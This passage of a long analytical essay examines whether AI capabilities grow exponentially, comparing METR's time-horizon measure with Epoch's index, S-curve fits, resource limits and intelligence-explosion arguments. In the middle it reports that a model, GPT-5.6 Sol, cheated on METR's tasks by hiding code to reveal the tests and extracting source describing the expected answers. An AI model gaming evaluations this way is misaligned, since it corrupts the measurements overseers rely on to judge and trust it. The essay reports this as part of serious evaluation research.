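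Epoch's formula becomes METR's if C is the logarithm of the horizon, h, and D is the logarithm of the task's length. METR reports h, which grows exponentially, and Epoch reports the equivalent of log h, which grows linearly. Either organisation could convert its results to the other's scale without retesting any models.

Comparing two models gives a rough conversion between the index and the horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points and the horizon grew about 61-fold, or nearly six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double in a little over three months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for recent years.

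Whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially depends on the scale, and test scores have no natural unit. Lewis compares the problem to temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C doesn't make something twice as hot, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. The zero on Epoch's capability index is also a convention, and an earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7 instead of 150. Even the claim that each extra point is an equal improvement depends on which curve is fitted to the test results, and other curves can fit them just as well.

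The horizon avoids this problem as a measure of time, since minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises very steeply as a task gets more difficult for them. If so, exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in the difficulty a model can handle. He also shows that if the horizon were capability itself, the update from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5.

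In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat the length of tasks that AI systems can complete as a measure of capability. They conclude from a doubling time of seven months that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. Their arithmetic is right for task length, and they add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But "1,000 times as capable" here means only that the systems can do tasks 1,000 times as long. The same progress would be a gain of about 40 points on Epoch's index.

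The horizon can still be a useful scale. Employers pay for work by the hour, so it makes sense to count in hours when estimating how much labour AI could replace. Measuring danger in hours, index points or anything else would require a reason to think that danger grows with that quantity.

Lewis also worries that the choice of tests may explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Both measures show it, but they may not be independent confirmation. Test designers choose tests that can separate the current models, and around that time they added many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as developers began training models to reason step by step. METR's set likewise moves from very short tasks to longer ones that require several steps. The new tests may separate these models more finely, which would make steady progress look like a sudden gain. Lewis's account fits the data but doesn't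 rule out a real acceleration.

The index may also no longer be rising at a steady rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) draws on access to the company's unreleased models. Its central estimate, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) From public models alone, one can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

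### Exponential inputs, linear outputs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five uses of computers: chess, Go, predicting how proteins fold, forecasting the weather, and modelling oil reservoirs. In each, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvements in performance.

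Thorstad adds a second argument, based on hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad writes that many readers may find implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts that conclusion must explain what kind of intelligence could have grown so much, and why a further increase of that size should give machines extraordinary powers.

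The hardware argument is a good reason not to treat growth in computing power as growth in intelligence. It is weaker as evidence that intelligence has grown slowly, because it relies on an intuition about a quantity that nobody has defined.

Thompson's linear result for chess and Go depends on using Elo ratings, just as METR's exponential result depends on using hours. A fixed difference in Elo points corresponds to fixed odds of winning. In chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Weather forecasting is better evidence for Thorstad's view, because forecasters can measure their errors in units that matter outside the test, such as degrees.

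Thorstad invited opponents to propose a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. A year later METR published a measure that meets half of his challenge, the length of tasks that AI can complete. Task length grows exponentially and has practical meaning outside the laboratory, but it would take a separate argument to show that a thousandfold increase in task length brings a thousandfold increase in power over the world.

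*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that "effective compute" grows at least tenfold a year. This figure is the product of three trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. According to the paper, this could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. Recent growth has been roughly linear on Epoch's index and exponential when measured by time horizon. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has come with about 15 more points on the index and something like a tenfold longer time horizon.

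Even linear progress would not be reassuring, because a small gain in a score can be enough to make a system useful. A chess program that improves by the same number of points every year will keep losing to the world champion until it is strong enough to win. The score a system needs varies with the job. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so the last fraction of a per cent is worth more than all the earlier gains. But in scientific research, a system that rarely succeeds could still be enormously valuable if its few successes were breakthroughs.

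Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, while its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

### What the horizon leaves out

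A system that fails half the time is useless for many jobs. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are several times shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Under the formula with β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

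METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and none requires knowledge of a particular workplace. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, who might take much longer than an experienced colleague. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

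METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses data from the work of the company's own researchers to estimate how often its AI agents succeed. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

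Ramez Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He says AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's numbers support Naam's view that AI handles shorter tasks in practice than METR's estimates suggest. Under METR's formula, with an assumed slope (β) of 1 and a typical length for each group of tasks, they imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and between two and a half and three hours in October. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, released in February, is about 12 hours. But the horizon calculated from OpenAI's numbers also roughly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. The calculation rests on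 four numbers and the assumed slope, and Naam's comparison covers a shorter period at a stricter standard. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, these figures give more reason to doubt how long a task AI can handle in practice than to doubt that the length is growing exponentially.

Cheating has made the recent numbers harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year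 and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The two higher figures are also beyond the range that the task set can measure.

METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

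Training may explain part of that difference. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Time horizons are also easiest to measure on tasks that a computer can check, so METR's original chart drew most of its evidence from the kind of work where AI was likely to improve fastest.

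## How far can an exponential trend be extrapolated?

The second step of the argument is a forecast. Even if the time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, that growth must eventually stop, and the forecast depends on whether anyone can predict when.

### Why early data can't settle it

Suppose E is the value that an exponential would have reached by some date, and L is the ceiling of a logistic curve that starts out the same way. Then

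logistic value = E / (1 + E/L)

While E is small compared with L, the divisor is close to 1 and the curves nearly coincide.

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | How far the logistic is below the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% | 80% |

When the exponential is at a tenth of the logistic curve's ceiling, the two curves differ by 9%. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, so a 9% gap would be too small to detect. But the exponential would reach the ceiling after only 3.3 more doublings, which takes about thirteen months if the doubling time is four months.

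Forecasters are in a worse position than the table suggests because they don't know the exponential's growth rate in advance. They estimate it from the same few data points, and a slightly lower estimate hides much of the early shortfall.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fits four shapes to the logarithm of the time horizon: a straight line (exponential growth), two curves that bend upwards, and one that levels off. All four match the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028 and one of the upward curves reaches it in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never does. The paper also fits a hyperbolic curve with a singularity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about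 it.

### A curve that flattened too early

Ge and colleagues make the most detailed case that METR's data show an S-curve. They fit a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the steepest growth was already over. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

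They also offer an explanation. A language model has some ability without step-by-step reasoning, and training it to reason multiplies that ability:

horizon = scale × base × (1 + c × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the parameter c sets how much reasoning adds. In this model, base ability was levelling off when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and reasoning then kept the total growing. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying evenly spaced S-curves together gives exponential growth at first, then a steadily falling percentage growth rate, and a plateau after the last inflection point. Sustained exponential growth would therefore need a steady supply of new breakthroughs.

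They compare the curves by calculating the average squared gap between each one and METR's horizons. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two multiplied S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two multiplied splines (flexible curves with no set shape) | 512 | 23 minutes |
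| Two multiplied exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn against concluding from the single S-curve's large lead in the table that it is the best model. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their own models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. The curves were also fitted to different targets. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve minimises errors in minutes, and the multiplied curves maximise the probability of the task results. The last row shows how much this distorts the comparison. Two multiplied exponentials can closely match a single exponential if c is close to zero, so they could hardly do so much worse than METR's curve if both had been fitted to the same target.

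The choice between minutes and logarithms also helps explain the early inflection point. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 7 minutes instead of 3.5, and misses a newer model's 160-minute horizon by 15%, or 24 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are about 12 and 576, so the miss on the newer model counts nearly fifty times as much. In logarithms, the miss on GPT-4 counts about 25 times as much.

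A curve fitted to the horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Their horizons had risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, which the steep middle of an S-curve can match closely. Fitting in minutes makes sense if every horizon is uncertain by about the same number of minutes, but METR's confidence intervals run from roughly half the estimate to double it for both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That favours fitting the logarithms of the horizons instead.

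Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which in this case is 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was about 138 minutes on the estimates that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours at most.

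Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, and errors in the estimated task lengths could mean that the true figure is up to 60% lower. But Claude Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. That claim is secondhand, and the newer measurements use different tasks. Still, only a large error repeated across several models would bring them all back under seven hours.

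The forecast from the model with two S-curves stayed close to METR's for longer, until July 2026. By then, a horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's older estimate would have reached about seven hours. The model's S-curve for reasoning was near its inflection point at that time, which left room for roughly one more doubling, to 14 hours. Mythos's horizon of 16 hours is within the error bars of that ceiling, but a horizon of a working week would be beyond them.

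So both forecasts of a plateau look wrong, at least about timing. The argument that short records can't rule out an S-curve still holds, since a logistic curve with a higher ceiling would also fit the new points. The claim that growth depends on further breakthroughs still holds too, though Ge and colleagues say that judging whether to expect them requires knowledge of the field. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own model as a competing hypothesis. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

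Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the problem of testing a curve on the data that shaped it. It fits eight curves to the earlier part of a record, checks their forecasts against the next six months, then adds another data point and repeats. On three of four measures, including METR's horizon, progress had sped up since 2023. The best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. (For the horizon, these are straight lines on a logarithmic scale.)

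This supports the idea that reasoning was a separate technology with its own growth rate. It can't show whether reasoning will level off, because none of the eight curves was an S-curve. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on its fourth measure, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

### Two years ahead

If growth does stay exponential, the forecast still depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the formula is

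horizon = 12 hours × 2^(time elapsed / doubling time)

METR's data have yielded doubling times of 89 days (for models released since 2024), about four months, and 196 days (for models released since 2019).

| Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50 hours | 210 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 770 hours |
| 196 days | 23 hours | 44 hours | 160 hours |

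After six months, the highest forecast is about twice the lowest, which is hardly more than the uncertainty in a single measurement. After two years, the highest is 22 times the lowest. The forecasts for February 2028 range from four weeks to about twenty months of full-time work. These are all far longer than the tasks METR could test in February 2026, when its longest task took less than 30 hours.

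An error in the starting point affects the forecasts less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon in February was six hours, every figure in the table halves, and each forecast horizon is reached one doubling time later. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the task length that OpenAI's agents manage in the company's own research. A constant gap of that size would delay every forecast horizon by about five doublings, or twenty months at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that the growth rate is also wrong.

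The fastest doubling time may be partly due to how difficulty varies with task length in METR's test. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of the easier range between mid-2024 and early 2025.

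That can't be the whole explanation, because the pace continued afterwards. The horizon doubled about every hundred days between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, and a year later, when Opus 4.6's was 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

Other technologies give some idea of how quickly such forecasts deteriorate. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies and made forecasts from each point in the past using only earlier data. They treat progress as a steady exponential trend plus a random shock each year. In the simplest version of their model, which ignores any link between one year's shock and the next, the typical error in the logarithm of the forecast is

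K × √(T + T²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, T is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many years of data went into it. The T under the root comes from the shocks that accumulate along the way. T²/m comes from misjudging the growth rate, an error that compounds every year.

If a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides the outcome by 1.5, a two-year forecast based on seven years of data is typically off by a factor of 1.9. The error rises to a factor of 3.3 at five years and 7.4 at ten. With only two years of data, which is about what is available to anyone extrapolating from models released since 2024, the factors are 2.3, 5.5 and 23. Using the longer record reduces the calculated error, but that record includes a period of slower progress that may no longer be relevant.

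Farmer and Lafond's formula for the likely size of forecast errors also assumes that the underlying trend stays exponential.

### Two predicted catastrophes

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

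population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot projected that the human population would become infinite on that date. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the obstacles to its own growth.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
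| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula predicted population well for thirty years. Its predictions for 1975 and 1990 were even slightly too low, so the totals alone gave no reason to doubt it. But the percentage growth rate, which the formula says must always rise, had peaked in the 1960s and was falling because people were having fewer children, for reasons the equation didn't include. The growth rate revealed the formula's failure much earlier than the population did, which is a reason to watch the doubling time of AI time horizons more closely than the latest record.

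*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model called World3 that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. Unlike von Foerster's formula, World3 included many limits to growth, and the four writers believed that exponential growth would reach them surprisingly soon. In the model's standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century until resources become scarce, and then industrial output and population collapse.

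Critics often quote a table in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) that shows known oil reserves lasting 20 years if consumption keeps growing exponentially. The world has since used more than twice those reserves, and known reserves are larger than they were in 1972. Economists also complained that the model had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so companies look for more of it or switch to something else.

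Defenders reply that the table illustrated the arithmetic of exponential growth and wasn't a prediction. The same table gives 50 years if reserves are five times as large, and no run of the model showed the world collapsing by the 1990s. In 2008, Graham Turner compared the standard run with thirty years of data and found a close match. In 2021, Gaya Herrington made a similar comparison and found that the data best fit two scenarios in which growth stops within a couple of decades, one of which ends in collapse.

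Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* are right that the book didn't predict collapse in the twentieth century. But the close match they cite between its model and later data is weaker evidence than it seems, because, as Herrington notes, the model's scenarios hardly diverge before about 2020. Data from before a turning point are of little use in predicting whether it will come, whether the prediction is a collapse or a plateau.

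Some current warnings about AI also extrapolate from a recent trend. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Cotra qualifies the claim with "naively", and she also says that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The article reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

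### The opposite mistake

Forecasters have also predicted plateaus that didn't come. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) collects examples, including Ge and colleagues' forecast. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's annual outlook repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off at about the rate at the time, but installations rose from about 17 gigawatts a year in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The agency reasonably describes these projections as scenarios based on existing policies, but many readers used them as forecasts.

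Forecasters have made the same mistake about AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The examples of plateaus predicted too early show that "it can't go on forever" is a poor basis for predicting when a trend will stop. They don't prove that plateaus are rare. Astral Codex Ten gives the air speed record as a real plateau, stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody has had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

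For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one common version,

chance of lasting at least x more years = age / (age + x)

If AI's present trend began in 2019, it is about seven years old, and under this rule it has a 78% chance of lasting another two years and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. If the relevant trend is instead the faster one that began in 2024, it was two years old in early 2026, and its chance of lasting another two years is only 50%. The rule provides no way to choose between these trends. It is also meant for cases where we know only a trend's age, and we know quite a lot about the resources that AI growth uses.

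### What could run out

Exponential growth in AI has required exponential growth in computing power, which needs electricity, chips and money. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the largest training run these resources would allow in 2030 is about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training required. On that estimate, training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The tightest constraints were electricity and the capacity to make chips.

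Supplying enough electricity is difficult because power stations and grid connections take years to build. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, estimated that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Developers can find the power more easily by spreading a training run over several sites, but the sites then need very fast connections between them.

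Developers may run out of human writing to train on sooner. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public human-written text. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning could ease this limit, because it lets a model learn from its own attempts at a problem. But it works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human data might slow progress more in areas where answers are hard to check.

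A developer that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold, to half, without buying more chips. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If Faisal is right that the updated horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

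Exponential growth in training costs must eventually outrun the money available. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run in 2039 would cost about $36 trillion, more than the current annual GDP of the United States. Long before then, investors would want to see revenue comparable to the spending.

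Running short of money would probably slow the growth of capability rather than stop it. Google DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year through rising spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms. If spending stayed at its current level, the other two trends would still give 4.5-fold growth a year. A horizon that had been doubling every four months might then double about every six and a half, if it kept its past relation to effective compute. Growth may be slower than this, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, so a freeze in spending could slow that work too.

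These estimates put the hard limits on power and money around 2030 or later. The supply of human-written text is the most likely to become a limit before then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would cause a major slowdown over the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

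## Can AI that does AI research make growth faster than exponential?

Neither exponential growth nor Kurzweil's double exponential ever becomes infinite. As Genewein and colleagues note, only hyperbolic growth leads to a mathematical singularity, so anyone who expects one has to explain why the growth rate of AI should keep rising. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research.

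### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good gave this argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that many later accounts also focused on dramatic scenarios in which AI development rapidly becomes fully automated.

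Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 100 designs one with 150, which designs one with 175, then 187.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 200. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism in economic terms, arguing that there may be no explosion if improvements get harder to find or if something outside the loop holds it back.

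The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 73 generations. With one generation a year, that is exponential growth. But if more intelligent machines also work faster, so that the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years.

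Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds over dozens of generations. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

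Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, breaks the problem into two parts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. In Bostrom's numerical example, human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The system initially contributes as much effort as the humans do, and its contribution grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

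The example also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by another unit. That assumption greatly affects the result. The table keeps Bostrom's starting speed and changes only the recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 17.9 months | 18 months |
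| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Never |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,150 years | Never |

The three versions differ by only a few months at the first doubling, so an early burst of progress would be weak evidence of which one was correct.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, if the first human-level AI were a computer emulation of a human brain, programmers could quickly make it run faster by simplifying the emulation. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks it shows only that a new technology has some easy improvements. Bostrom concedes that improving emulations might soon bring diminishing returns.

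### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation covers all these cases:

dA/dt = k × Aᵖ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent p measures how strongly today's technology speeds up further progress. If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and if A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1/(k × (p − 1)) years.

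In this table A starts at 1, and k is set so that the exponential version doubles every year.

| p | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 | Never |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 194 | Never |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 | After 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 11 | – | – | After 2.9 years |

Cunningham and colleagues call the exponential case a "knife-edge" because even the smallest change in p leads to one of the other two cases. If AI progress came from feedback alone, steady exponential growth would be a remarkable coincidence. A more natural explanation for the past trend is that companies have added researchers and computing power exponentially.

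No real technology becomes infinite, so p must eventually fall. Genewein and colleagues expect ordinary frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before the mathematical singularity. A realistic intelligence explosion is therefore a period during which p stays above 1, and its importance depends on how long it lasts and how much AI improves during it.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching that level would take very fast growth sustained over many orders of magnitude, which is unusual for any quantity. Thorstad concludes that the claim starts out improbable, and that showing that it is possible isn't enough to make it credible.

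He is right about Chalmers's machine, but a much smaller explosion could still matter greatly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines one as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. (Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.) That kind of explosion could end after a few years' worth of progress, and it needs less evidence to be credible than Chalmers's machine does.

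Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

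He also expects bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work that fills 90 of them. Even if that work becomes instantaneous, the other ten days remain, so the project gets at most ten times faster. Even so, at ten times the present speed, a decade of AI progress would take a year.

Experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow tenth. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents are better at choosing what to test, but each test takes them just as long. An agent that spots a promising hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one that spots it 10% of the time. When tests were a hundred times slower, even an agent that always chose perfectly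 needed 902 units of time, up from 9.4.

Luuk's model has this ceiling because he assumes that intelligence never makes tests faster. He accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But some of it remains even there, since Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

Finally, Thorstad points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that depends on better hardware. Chan and colleagues are more concerned about software, because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, on chips it already has. Software has had a lot of room for improvement so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on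 a basic measure of training fell 700-fold by 2026. Some kinds of improvement are limited, however, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as efficient.

### Can AI labour outrun diminishing returns?

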